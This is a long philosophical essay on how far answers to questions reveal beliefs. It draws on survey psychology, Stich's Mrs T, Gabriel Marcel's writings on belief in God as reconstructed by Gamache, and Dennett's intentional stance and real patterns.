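# Whether another agent's beliefs can be known from its answers to questions

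## What links an answer to a belief?

A belief is the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Examples in Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) include the beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4, that God exists and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Philosophers and psychologists use the word without the doubt that "I believe so" often signals in everyday English. A person believes that there is a mug on the desk, or that this is the twenty-first century, usually without thinking about it.

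Nobody can see another person's beliefs, so the usual way to learn about them is to ask. Doctors, pollsters, lawyers and parents all depend on this, and people now also question computer programs and get fluent answers. "Elicitation" means any procedure intended to draw out what an agent believes, whether by a question, a rating scale or a bet. Because an answer is a piece of behaviour and a belief is a state of the agent who answers, how much the answer reveals about the belief depends on the process that connects them.

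### From question to answer

Suppose a hiker reaches a footbridge and asks a man who lives nearby, "Is the bridge safe?" He says, "Yes." His reply expresses a belief that the bridge is safe only if he understood the question, had or formed a view, was willing to state it, and had words available that fit it. Survey researchers use a very similar list. The psychologist Roger Tourangeau (1984), in the National Academies Press' *Background Papers*, divided answering a question into comprehension, retrieval from memory, judgment and response. Retrieval and judgment together amount to having or forming a view, and response covers both willingness and wording. Tourangeau added that people do not always follow this order. Some refuse to answer before searching their memory, and some choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question.

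Understanding can fail without anyone noticing. The man may be thinking of a single walker in dry weather, while the hiker has a party of thirty behind her. His "yes" then expresses a belief, but not about the crossing she has in mind. People can misunderstand plain factual questions too. Tourangeau points out that when an interviewer asks whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks, some people will count back fourteen days and others will take the current calendar week plus the one before. Schober and colleagues (2018), in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, gave people standard definitions of survey questions they had just answered. The respondents had interpreted even "Have you smoked more than 100 cigarettes?" in very different ways, and discussing the definitions with the interviewer did not always clear up the confusion.

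If the man does understand the question, he still needs a view. He may already have one because he read the last inspection report, or he may never have considered the matter and say yes because he can see two people crossing. Tourangeau borrows the term "nonattitudes" for topics on which people have no settled opinion. When asked for one anyway, they start with whatever comes to mind first, such as a cliché or something they once did, decide which answer it supports, and combine it with anything else they recall. He expects such answers to be unreliable because something different may come to mind next week. People with real information can also weigh it badly. People tend to overestimate the chance of rare but memorable events because examples come to mind easily, so a neighbour who had the same facts but had just watched a report about a collapsed bridge might well say no.

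An answer also depends on whether the person is willing to say what they believe. A man who owns a café across a footbridge might think its planks are rotten but say the bridge is safe because he would lose customers otherwise. The motives are often milder. According to Tourangeau, people leave things out to avoid embarrassment, invent things to avoid disappointing the interviewer, and sometimes report an opinion only because admitting they have none is awkward. In a later review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (2018), Tourangeau found the four-step model of how people answer survey questions still useful but conceded that it had neglected motivational and social sources of error.

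Finally, the available answers may not fit what a person believes. A man who thinks the bridge is sound except after heavy rain has to simplify his view if the hiker will accept only yes or no. Survey respondents have to choose among options someone else wrote, and they often take the first acceptable one. People also differ in how sure they want to be before they commit to an answer, so two neighbours with the same doubts may answer differently because one would rather say something than nothing and the other dislikes being wrong.

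The hiker hears "yes" from the man who misunderstood her question, the man who made up his mind a second ago, the café owner and the man who was thinking of dry days. She could tell them apart by asking more questions or by watching whether they cross.

### Some distinctions

Most philosophers treat belief as an attitude to a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can share the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives this as the standard usage. Belief in this sense, or "belief-that", means taking a proposition to be true, for example that the bridge is safe.

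Believing that something is true differs from asserting it, which is an act. The café owner asserts something he does not believe. The encyclopedia gives the opposite example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes Stalin's purges are wrong but does not say so. Belief typically leads to assertion only when conditions favour sincere speech, and the questioner seldom knows whether they do.

Knowledge requires more than belief. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier attacked that analysis in 1963, but most of its successors still make knowledge a kind of belief. If a bridge collapses under a hiker, he did not know that it was safe, though he may well have believed it. An examiner who marks answers right or wrong is therefore not yet measuring belief, because a wrong answer can accurately express a belief, and a lucky guess can be right without expressing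 any belief.

People also keep their beliefs when they are not thinking about them. When the man considers the bridge and judges it safe, his belief is occurrent, meaning that he is consciously thinking it. While he sleeps, he holds the same belief dispositionally, meaning that he would judge the bridge safe if the subject came up. A question often just turns a dispositional belief into an occurrent one, but this can be hard to distinguish from making up one's mind on the spot. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets seems to believe already that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than eleven, though it is implausible that each of these is stored separately in memory. One common proposal is that people implicitly believe whatever they can swiftly derive from what they have stored. But swiftness comes in degrees, so under this proposal there is no sharp line between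 a belief that someone had before the question and a conclusion that they drew because of it.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Standard treatments tie this number to betting. If the man thinks the bridge is three times as likely to be safe as unsafe, his credence that it is safe is 0.75, and he should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is safe and nothing otherwise.

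All-or-nothing belief may not just be high credence. Someone with a ticket in a large fair lottery may put the chance of losing at 0.9999 and still regard the result as open, so it seems wrong to say they believe they will lose. The same person may simply believe that their son is at school, with a credence well below 0.9999. If both descriptions are right, a rational person can be more confident of something they do not believe than of something they do, and no fixed threshold can convert a plain "yes" into a number.

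Belief can also be belief-in, which is trust in or commitment to a person, a cause or God. In his Gifford lecture *Belief ‘In’ and Belief ‘That’*, the philosopher H. H. Price distinguished two senses of "believe in". Believing in fairies is only believing that they exist, which is belief-that, while believing in one's doctor is trusting or esteeming him. Price suggests that when Columbus sailed in 1492, some geographers may also have accepted that a westerly route to the Indies existed, but Columbus was prepared to risk his life on it.

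The two senses of "believe in" can make an honest answer misleading. Price imagines a girl, Belinda, who says she no longer believes in Santa Claus because his presents have got worse. She has lost her trust in him but still thinks he exists, so a researcher who took her to be denying his existence would have misunderstood her.

Price also considered whether trust might reduce to belief-that. Believing in my doctor cannot be only believing that he is good at curing diseases, since I may believe that someone is very good at extracting information by torture and not believe in him at all. The reduction therefore also needs the belief that it is good that the doctor has his skill. Price found this version much more plausible, though it is harder to say whether it captures the trust itself. Gabriel Marcel, the French philosopher, took belief-in to be belief proper and denied that questions addressed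 to a person as a whole have a yes-or-no answer.

### Three accounts of what a belief is

Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that someone believes something, and the disagreement affects what an answer could be evidence of.

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an inner state that represents it and plays the right causal role. The state must be available for reasoning and planning, for instance when someone decides which way to walk home. On this view, the stored state causes an honest "yes". Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept something like this view.

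According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to have a set of dispositions, or tendencies to act, speak or feel in certain ways under certain conditions. Someone who believes that a bridge is safe will tend to say so when asked, to cross it without hesitation and to feel surprise if it gives way. Saying "yes" is only one tendency in the set that makes up the belief.

Interpretationism is the view that an agent has the beliefs assigned to it by the interpretation that makes the most rational sense of its behaviour. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. For interpretationists, an answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret.

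### The case of Mrs T

A single answer can settle little about what a speaker believes, even when the speaker is sincere. The philosopher Stephen Stich (1983) gives a real example in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. When he was a child, he knew a woman he calls Mrs T, who worked for his family. She had followed politics closely as a young woman, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she would still recount the assassination and explain its consequences.

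In her seventies her memory began to fail, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot recent events first. Later she could not say how the Senate differed from the House, what a president did or who George Washington was. Stich reports that some weeks before her death she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but not whether he was alive or dead. She did not know what an assassination was or whether an assassinated person dies, and no longer remembered what dying was. When the questioner came back to McKinley, she repeated without hesitation that he had been assassinated.

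Just about everyone Stich asked said that she did not believe McKinley was assassinated. Their reason is that nobody can believe a man was assassinated if they have no idea what assassination is or how death differs from life. She says the right words sincerely, but nothing else in her mind connects with them. Each of the three accounts can explain part of this reaction. A dispositionalist, for example, can say that she still tends to produce the sentence but has lost nearly all the other tendencies that normally go with it. She would show no surprise, for instance, if McKinley walked into the room.

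Stich himself was arguing against a version of representationalism in which a belief is a sentence in an inner code. Which belief it is depends on its causal potential, meaning what the sentence would do in combination with other inner sentences, whether or not those others are present. He pictures the sentences as lines on a tiny screen, and Mrs T's illness as erasing all but one. If someone restored the missing lines, the remaining line would combine with them as before and yield the conclusion that McKinley is dead. Its causal potential is therefore unchanged, so the theory implies that Mrs T still has that belief.

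The evidence against that verdict is informal. Stich doesn't count the people he asked, says the dialogue went "something like" his report of it, and stipulates that the illness erased memories and left everything else intact. He also warns that intuitions about what someone believes shift easily with the framing of the question. Another of his examples is more ordinary and perhaps more persuasive as a result. His eight-year-old son could assert that E = mc², as could most literate Americans. Stich felt strongly that the boy's belief was radically different from the one he would express in the same words after a decade or two of studying science. The boy lacked a large body of surrounding beliefs.

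Stich concludes from these cases that what a belief is about depends on the believer's whole network of related beliefs, a view called holism. Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of an inner language of thought, objected that holism would be fatal to psychology. *Two-Factor Theories, Meaning Holism, and Intentionalistic Psychology*, a reply to Fodor, sets out his reasoning. No two people share all their beliefs, so on this view no two people are ever in the same mental state, and a psychological law about people who believe a given thing would never cover more than one person.

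Mrs T's case does not establish full holism. She had lost the belief that assassinated people die, which is close to a definition, but she had also lost almost everything else. Her case is therefore consistent with both full holism and the more modest claim that a belief depends on a few others especially close to it. Stich himself did not think there was always a sharp answer. His *Reply to Egan* describes his 1983 account as one on which statements about what people believe are vague, depend on context and are relative to the observer who makes them.

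The modest claim is enough to create a problem for anyone who infers beliefs from single answers. Mrs T would get full marks on a history quiz that asked only what happened to McKinley. We learn that something is missing only when she is asked about death and what an assassination is. Her replies change what we can reasonably infer from her sentence about McKinley, even though she says it exactly as she did twenty years earlier. The same sentence is good evidence from most speakers, because an answer is evidence of a belief when people who hold the belief give that answer more often than people who do not.

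## Are there questions about a person that no yes or no can answer?

The hiker can remedy each of her difficulties at the footbridge. She can tell the man how large her party is, ask what he has seen for himself, or find someone who has no café to protect. But Gabriel Marcel thought that some questions about people cannot be answered adequately with "yes" or "no", however honest, well informed and articulate the person answering is. His main example was "Do you believe in God?"

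During the First World War, the philosopher and playwright Gabriel Marcel (1889–1973) helped run a Red Cross service that sought news of missing soldiers. Wadge (1972), in *The Influence of Royce on the philosophy of Gabriel Marcel*, describes how relatives and friends came to him every day and often learned that the man they were asking about had died. Wadge traces a turn in Marcel's philosophy to the contrast between the impersonal details in the service's files and questionnaires and the tragedy behind each of them.

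From 1914 to 1923 Marcel kept a philosophical diary, the *Metaphysical Journal*. In March 1914 he wrote that he felt embarrassed when people asked whether he believed, because "There is nothing on which one can interrogate or answer." He became a Catholic only in 1929. In a few entries from 1918 he developed the remark into an argument. The philosopher Joseph Gamache reconstructs it in *Gabriel Marcel in 1918* (2021), going through the entries by date and adding numbering and labels that Marcel's text lacks.

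### The entries of 1918

On 23 July Marcel analysed what a question is. Anyone who asks a question assumes that it has several possible answers, that exactly one is true, and that he cannot tell which. A true answer must bear on the question, rule out every option but one, and have some basis. Gamache calls these conditions relevance, specification and foundation. If the hiker asks whether the bridge is safe, "It's a pretty bridge" is not relevant, "It might be" leaves both options open, and a "yes" based on a coin toss has no foundation.

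The facts settle such a question before anyone asks it, but the asker needs another person, whom Marcel calls a "thou", to report them. This works well for the date of Descartes' death. Marcel then turned at once to a hard case, "Are you content?" In Gamache's version, Jay asks Kay, supposing that she either is or is not content and that she will tell him which. Kay now has to ask herself. If Jay needed someone to tell him the fact, Kay seems to need someone to tell her, and then that person needs someone too. The question is hard for Kay because she has to report a fact about herself, although we expect questions about ourselves to be easy.

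The regress starts only if Kay has to find out whether she is content in roughly the way Jay does. Jay needs an informant because he has no other access to how she feels. Kay may simply feel content, as she might feel a toothache, without consulting anybody. If the regress did start, it would also prevent her from saying whether she likes French beans, which Marcel later that year treated as a question people can answer. The regress therefore cannot explain why some questions about a person have answers and others do not.

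In August, Marcel took up the American philosopher Josiah Royce's idea that interpretation always involves an interpreter, something to interpret, and someone who receives the interpretation. Marcel pictured two strangers making conversation on a train. Each asks questions, interprets the replies for himself and builds up a sort of biography of the other. Sometimes the relation changes, and the two stop being "somebody" and "somebody else" and become "us". Marcel called the first way of getting to know a person "pure dialectics" and contrasted it with love, in which one no longer treats the other as an object to find out about.

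In the entry of 8 December, Marcel argues that a person is not just a grouping of answers. Suppose one of the travellers has learned that the other is a dentist, comes from Lille and is afraid of dogs, and he asks what the man is apart from all that. He may want more facts of the same kind, such as that the man is married. If not, he is asking for something that would not answer any question anyone could formulate. Marcel concluded that we have no right to say that a person reduces to the answers.

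This shows less than Marcel needed. Someone who thinks a person is nothing beyond the full list of truths about him can agree that no further question is possible, because on their view there is nothing further to ask about. The reasoning also applies to a bicycle. If I know that it is black, Dutch and second-hand, and ask what it is apart from those properties, I face the same two options. Marcel still had to show that people differ from bicycles in this respect.

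Four days later Marcel believed he had found the "vital link", which was that people can answer only questions that bear on information they can provide. They can answer "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" and "Do you like French beans?" but not "Are you virtuous?" or "Are you courageous?", because these concern the person as a whole. The more a question does so, Marcel wrote, "the more the questions and even the answers lose their meaning", and for this reason he thought it at bottom meaningless to ask someone whether he believes in God. Gamache calls the first kind local questions (Marcel's word was "detailed") and the second kind global questions. On Gamache's reading, a global question loses its meaning because it fails the July test of offering a definite set of options of which exactly one is true.

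Marcel concluded that a person cannot really know whether someone else believes in God. He thought people cannot really know whether they themselves believe either, because they question themselves in much the same way as they question others. He held that belief in God is a "mode of being" rather than a characteristic that someone has.

### Forms, mysteries and a quarrel

Marcel returned to these ideas for decades. In *Being and Having*, which includes his diary from 1929 to 1933, he wrote, "I do not know myself what I believe." He thought that nobody can settle whether she believes in God by searching through her beliefs for that one. Gamache explains the paradox by imagining an inventory. If beliefs were items in a store, a person could list every proposition, person and cause that she believes or believes in, and check whether God was on the list.

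Marcel found another example in official forms. In *The Mystery of Being*, his Gifford Lectures at Aberdeen in 1949 and 1950, he remarks that he does not feel himself to be the person described under "son of", "born at" and "occupation". Yet, in a sentence Gamache quotes, "everything I enter under these headings is strictly true." A clerk can use the entries to pick him out from everyone else, but he cannot learn from them who he is. Marcel worried that people who fill in enough forms begin to think of themselves as the sum of the entries.

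By then he called such questions mysteries, as distinct from problems. A mystery involves the questioner himself, so it becomes a different question when someone else asks it. A problem is an obstacle in front of a person, such as a flat tyre, that anyone with the right technique could remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gabriel (-Honoré) Marcel* gives freedom and love as perhaps his purest examples of mysteries.

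In *Creative Fidelity*, Marcel asks us to imagine a "mental autopsy", an examination that would establish what a dead man had felt about his relations or what his religious convictions were when he died. A man quarrels with his wife, perhaps over nothing much, and tells her that she is a nuisance and that he can't stand her any longer. A few minutes later a car hits and kills him. Marcel says it is impossible to say whether the man's last words expressed his definitive feelings about her, because "the personality infinitely transcends what we may call its snapshot states." What the man felt at that moment has to be set against a larger whole, which Marcel describes as "actually indeterminate".

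The example convincingly shows that one outburst, even if it is a man's last words, is poor evidence of what he felt about his wife, just as Mrs T's single sentence was poor evidence of what she believed about McKinley. But the rest of the evidence may be good. If the couple had been married for thirty years, and he had nursed her through two illnesses and usually apologised by bedtime, their friends would say that he loved her and had lost his temper. If he had already rented a flat and seen a solicitor, they would judge differently. Marcel describes only the quarrel, which is largely why we cannot decide. Some marriages may really have been undecided, so that even the husband could not have said whether he would come home. But Marcel uses the example to illustrate a general truth about persons, which is a much larger claim than that some marriages are undecided.

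### Gamache's reconstruction

Gamache argues that these texts amount to an unusual form of scepticism. An ordinary religious sceptic doubts whether anyone can know that God exists. Gamache's sceptic doubts whether she herself believes in God, and her first answer might have been yes or no. Marcel thought his aunt was an unbeliever who should have been less sure of her unbelief.

One reason to doubt that a yes or no can answer whether someone believes in God is that there seems to be no separate fact for her to report. When someone asks her for the capital of Afghanistan, "Kabul" comes to mind and she says it. A "yes" may come to mind just as fast when she is asked about God, but she distrusts it because she has not always lived as though it were true. So she tries to interpret her life instead. Churchgoing, prayer and charitable work suggest that she believes, while doubt, apathy and cruelty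 suggest that she does not. She must decide which of these are typical and which are lapses, and she can hardly do that without first assuming an answer. The individual acts need interpretation too, since giving money to a beggar may have been charity or a way of quieting a bad conscience.

A further reason is that, even if the woman's past all points to belief, she may be unable to tell whether her faith would survive a close friend's sudden death. Gamache illustrates this with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" so that it applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Until that time, every examined emerald is both green and grue, so the observations fit the predictions that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue equally well. Saul Kripke similarly asked what shows that someone who says "green" did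 not mean grue all along.

Gamache defines a "believer*" as somebody who believes as long as nobody persecutes him for his faith and abandons it otherwise. In another version, he believes only as long as he remains middle class. A comfortable person who has never faced persecution has a record that fits both a believer and a believer*. She can't settle which she is by appealing to her feelings or dispositions, since both can change. Marcel gives the example of a man who visits an invalid, feels pity and sincerely promises to come back. When the day arrives, the pity has gone and he has a more attractive invitation. His pity and sincerity when he made the promise don't settle whether he was faithful then or only faithful unless something better came up.

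Goodman's grue puzzle applies to all prediction, so the parallel with it cannot show that faith is especially hard to know. We can say that someone "likes*" French beans if they like them until next Tuesday and hate them afterwards. My past dinners fit that description as well as they fit plain liking. If this stopped me from knowing whether I believe in God, it would also stop me from knowing whether I like beans, and the distinction between global and local questions would disappear.

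There is also a more ordinary worry, which does not depend on Goodman, that I don't know how I would behave under pressure. How much this matters depends on the kind of belief. The man at the footbridge believes that the bridge is safe. If he saw a cyclist fall through it tomorrow, he would change his mind, and nobody would say that he had never believed it. With belief-in, the future matters more. If a man deserts his friend at the first sign of trouble, the friend may reasonably conclude that he was never much of a friend. But people can also lose a belief-in that they once had. Someone who gives up his faith after ten years in prison may well have believed until then. A definition that makes him a believer* from childhood obscures the difference between him and a person who would have given up his faith for a better job.

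The remaining reason for doubt is what Gamache calls the problem of credentials. Marcel found that the question "Who am I?" raises another, "Am I qualified to answer this question?" If I decide I am not, I can ask somebody else. But I would be the one choosing that person, so his authority seems to rest on the same judgment I have just doubted.

A person can choose a judge who is more reliable than they are. I know very little medicine, but my doctor's diagnosis is more reliable than mine would be. I only need to recognise a competent doctor, which takes less skill than being one. The choice of judge is a more serious worry when the question is about character, because people tend to consult friends who think well of them. A vain man will probably pick a flattering judge, though he could also ask someone less likely to flatter him, such as his sister.

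### Marcel's way out

Marcel did not think better questions could remove these doubts. He thought people who love one another come to know each other by sharing a life, which he called participation, and not by collecting answers. He thought something similar about faith. In a lecture five years after his conversion, he said that a person who accepts the faith of others as real contact with God is already in a state of mind that "either implies faith or is faith". He also thought that someone who can find no qualified human judge may appeal to God, the "absolute Thou", to tell him who he is.

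Gamache expresses this last step as two conditionals addressed to God: if I believe in You, You know it, and if I do not, You know that too. These conditionals fit badly with the argument they are supposed to complete. If God knows whether I believe, then either I do or I don't, and the question has the two options that a global question was supposed to lack. The doubt would then be about who can know the answer. Gamache does put it this way in his closing pages, where he says that a person can know whether she is a believer, though not by detecting a state of her soul or interpreting her behaviour. This claim is weaker than the one Marcel made in December 1918, and easier to accept.

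### Does it apply to belief-that?

Marcel wrote very little about belief-that, as Gamache acknowledges. In *Creative Fidelity* he says that he could not explain what he believes in by listing "a certain number of propositions which I hold to be true", but he assumes that he could write the list. He is more explicit in *Outlines of a Phenomenology of Having*, a lecture he gave to the Lyons Philosophical Society in 1933. There he treats an opinion as something a person has, much as a collector has drawings in a portfolio and can bring them out for a visitor. He thinks belief in God is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up his view by saying that we do not have a belief but are one. So by Marcel's own account, someone can show us an opinion by telling us that Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan.

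Gamache would extend the argument to some cases of belief-that, namely beliefs about God, oneself and other people. He reasons that if believing a proposition depends partly on what I would say, think or do in situations that have not arisen, I may not know whether I believe it. But the same reasoning applies to the belief that the bridge is safe. Whether the man believes this depends partly on whether he would walk across the bridge, yet he can still tell the hiker what he thinks.

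With some propositions, it is harder to tell whether a person believes them, and loyalty seems to be the reason. When a mother says that her son is innocent, she may have judged the evidence or may be standing by him, and she may not know which. Her answer mixes belief-that, that he is innocent, with belief-in, her trust in him. When the two are separate, belief-in is the difficult one. A woman who wonders whether she believes that God exists can consider whether God exists, which is how many philosophers think we answer such questions. Deciding that he does would not tell her whether she trusts him.

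### Meaningless, or a matter of degree?

"Are you courageous?" seems to offer two options, courageous and not courageous. Such a pair can fail when the question assumes something false, as when someone asks a man who stayed at home, "Did you enjoy the concert?" It can also fail when the key word has no sharp boundary. A man of middling height cannot give a correct yes or no to "Are you tall?" "Courageous" is vague in the same way, but a vague question is still meaningful because it has definite answers in clear cases. Some people are tall, and a woman who went back into a burning house twice to fetch her neighbours is courageous.

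Marcel's own words support this reading. He says that a question loses its meaning more and more as it concerns more of the person, so the loss is a matter of degree. *Outlines of a Phenomenology of Having* also describes an "imperceptible shading-off" between a feeling that I have and a feeling that I am. Marcel places belief in God at the far end of this scale, where no meaning is left, because it concerns the whole person. But the question "Are you alive?" also concerns the whole person, and it is easy to answer.

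A rating from 0 to 10 works less well for courage than for height, even if courage comes in degrees. A climber may be calm on a rock face and terrified of contradicting her employer, and her rating would depend on how much weight she gave each. Two people who both chose 6 might be brave in very different situations. A record of what the climber did on the mountain and in the office would tell us more. Marcel could reply that the record is only another grouping of answers, and Gamache could reply that somebody has to choose what goes into it. Gamache's reply is a fair warning to anyone who compiles her own record with a conclusion in mind, but other people can compile it and agree beforehand on what counts as courage. Biographers and juries face the same difficulty and handle it imperfectly.

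A scale suits belief in God less well. When the priest at a baptism asks, "Do you believe in God?", the candidate says, "I do." A number would be an absurd reply, because the candidate is committing himself, as a bride does with the same words, as well as reporting what he believes. Marcel was right that the question can be something other than a request for information, but the candidate's "I do" still answers it.

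### French beans

Liking French beans is a disposition, just as courage is. Someone who likes them tends to enjoy them, choose them from a menu and take a second helping. Neither the liking nor courage is a separate object inside her, and either could change. So we need to explain why Marcel put beans on one list and courage on the other.

Gamache's explanation is that I know at once that I like beans because I have eaten them. But a boastful man is just as immediately sure that he is brave, and people make mistakes about food. Marcel's 1933 lecture suggests a better answer. He says we can identify a feeling to the extent that we can isolate it and compare it with something we have, in the way that we have a cold or the measles. I can compare tonight's beans with last week's, but my courage is harder to isolate because it is involved in so much else that I do.

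The other differences are practical. A cook can test my taste for beans this evening, but courage is harder to test, because danger is rare and nobody has faced every kind. I also have no motive to deceive myself about beans, whereas most people want to be brave, and many want to be believers or non-believers. Finally, losing my faith or my nerve may force me to change the rest of my life, while losing my taste for beans only changes what my wife cooks.

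Together, these differences explain why an answer about beans usually tells us more than an answer about courage, but they are differences of degree. "Do you like living in Paris?" and "Do you love your brother?" fall in between, and it would be arbitrary to pick one as the point where a yes stops being informative. Local questions aren't completely local either, as Mrs T's answer about McKinley showed.

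### Knowing without a yes or no

Even if Marcel was right that "Do you believe in God?" offers no definite pair of options, it would not follow that I cannot know whether someone believes. If the question has no meaning, there is nothing for me to be ignorant of, and the statement "I cannot know whether she believes" is meaningless too. If the statement does make sense, it describes a fact I cannot reach, and the question must then have a meaning, contrary to Marcel's premise.

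People also know a lot that they can't express as a yes or a no. "What was your marriage like?" has no fixed list of possible answers, yet the widow in Marcel's story could talk about it for an evening. She might hesitate over "Did he love you?" and still know that he was impatient before dinner, that he was proud of her in company and that he had twice packed a suitcase. Anyone who heard all this would understand his feelings better than someone who heard only "yes".

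The same goes for belief in God. If a man prays when he is frightened, is embarrassed about it afterwards and has his children baptised without being sure why, neither "He believes" nor "He doesn't" is quite right, but the longer description is, and he or his wife could give it. Marcel seems to have accepted this in his later work. *Creative Fidelity* says that belief and disbelief exist together in the same soul, and that believers have a duty to become aware of the unbeliever in themselves. They could not do this if no one could know about such mixed states. He also came to insist that a mystery is not unknowable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

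The man's wife describes a pattern in what he does, says and feels over many years. Marcel was troubled because he looked for his belief as he might look for an item on an inventory and could not find it. Someone who thinks a belief is only ever a pattern like the one the wife describes would not expect to find it on an inventory.

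## Is a belief anything more than the pattern of behaviour it explains?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) thought that a belief is a pattern of this kind. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares two views of belief that most people think exclude each other. On the first, whether a man believes that there is milk in the fridge is a fact about his insides, like whether he has a virus. Other people can guess at it, and a brain scientist might one day check it. On the second, it is like whether he has style or talent, and the answer depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Dennett drew on both views, holding that beliefs are perfectly objective, but that we can detect them only by using a certain method of prediction and confirm them only by seeing how well it works.

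### Three ways to predict

Dennett often explained the method with a chess-playing computer. Suppose a woman is playing against one and wants to predict its next move. In principle, she could measure the state of every component and apply the laws of physics. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It works for everything, but here the calculation would be far too long. If she had a copy of the program, she could ignore the wiring and work out what the computer will do, assuming that nothing breaks. This is the design stance, and most of us take it towards an alarm clock when we check the time it is set for without caring whether it runs on a spring or a battery. She could also ask what a good player would do in the computer's position. If she is attacking its rook, it will probably move the rook or defend it. This is the intentional stance, and it is the one she would actually use in a game.

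Someone predicting what a game-playing computer will do saves work by moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, but each move adds a risk of error. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine is faulty, and a prediction from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly.

With people, Dennett breaks the intentional stance into steps. Suppose a neighbour wants to predict what the man who lives by the footbridge will do on Saturday morning. She first assumes that he is rational, then works out what he ought to believe, given where he has been. He walked past the bridge at eight while workmen were taping it off, so he ought to believe that it is closed. He has bought bread on the far side for years, so he ought to know that the baker shuts at noon and that there is a road bridge half a mile upstream. Dennett's rule is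 to credit people with the truths that their experience has made available and that matter to their interests. The neighbour therefore doesn't assume the man knows how many metres of tape the workmen used, although he could have found out.

Next she works out what he ought to want. Dennett's basic list includes survival, food, comfort, entertainment and the absence of pain, and people also want whatever they think will get them these things. The man has no bread in the house, so he ought to want some. Finally she asks what a rational person with those beliefs and desires would do, and predicts that he will leave by half past eleven and go by the road. She has reached a view about his beliefs without asking him anything.

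If she sees him walking towards the footbridge instead, she will not immediately decide he is irrational. He may have missed the tape or want to watch the repairs. A false belief needs a special explanation, and Dennett points out that the explanation usually consists of true beliefs. If the man thinks the bridge is open, perhaps somebody he rightly trusts told him so by mistake.

Predictions made from the intentional stance are rarely exact. We can't use it to predict the words a politician will use in a speech, but we may be able to predict that he will side with the unions against his party. In a typical chess position, dozens of moves are legal but perhaps half a dozen have any merit, so a player who can't predict her opponent's move can still rule out most of the legal moves.

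### What it takes to be a believer

Dennett holds that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. A true believer is a system "whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". It believes a proposition if that proposition belongs to the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. On this view, the man's belief that the bridge is closed consists in his behaving, and being ready to behave, in ways that this belief would make sensible.

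This definition seems to count far too many things as believers. Dennett raised the problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he was lecturing. We could explain why it stays still by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance gives us no new prediction about it. We already knew that it would stay still and chose its beliefs to fit. With a person or a chess computer, the stance often gives us predictions that we could not get in any other practical way.

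However, what is practical depends on who is predicting, so belief might be relative to the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who are to us as engineers are to a thermostat. They can predict everything we do from physics alone, so they have no need to treat us as believers. Dennett replied that the Martians would not see what different ways of doing the same thing have in common. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or somebody else could have placed it, and the market would have responded in the same way.

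He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear her ask the caller, who is bringing the boss home within the hour, to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate how the car will slow down at each junction and avoid every other vehicle to reach the same prediction, and he cannot see how the human did it without those calculations.

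The contest is good evidence that the pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it. It does not show that having beliefs is nothing more than fitting the pattern, because someone who thinks beliefs are inner states would also expect the wine to arrive.

Dennett accepted that a thermostat has a few very simple beliefs, a consequence of his view that many people find absurd. He admitted that these beliefs are hardly about heat, since the state that switches on the boiler would control the water level if the same device were connected to a water tank. But if engineers gave the thermostat a camera that could recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel, its states would have so many connections with the world that it would be hard to use them for anything else. Dennett thought that we differ from the simple thermostat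 in the same way, by having a very large number of such connections, and that there is no point at which adding connections produces real belief for the first time.

Jonathan Bennett, who broadly agreed with Dennett, thought Dennett need not have attributed beliefs to thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that we speak of beliefs only when doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The belief that the bridge is closed meets this test because it connects the man's early start, his warning to a passing hiker and his telephone call to the council. A simple thermostat does the same thing for the same physical reason every time, so it has no unrelated episodes for a belief to unite. Fodor and the philosopher John Searle instead held that an artefact's states are about something only because people use them that way, whereas human thoughts are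 about things in their own right. Dennett wrote that he had never believed in this difference.

### How a noisy pattern can be real

People forget things, get tired and change their minds, so no interpretation predicts them perfectly. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses printed dots to explain how a pattern can contain many errors and still be real. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black squares that Dennett calls "bar code". The program then adds random errors. Dennett printed six versions with different amounts of error, and one has so much that nobody could see the squares.

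Dennett then applies the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. For Dennett, a pattern is real if there is a shorter description, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Someone sending one of these pictures to a friend can list the colour of all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, it is shorter to send "bar code, except for these nine". A number up to 900 takes ten bits, so the exceptions take about 90 bits and the rule adds a few more. Even if a quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, an efficient code needs only about 730 bits to record which ones. If a random half have the wrong colour, this description is no shorter than the full list. The picture then no longer contains the bar code pattern, although the same program produced it.

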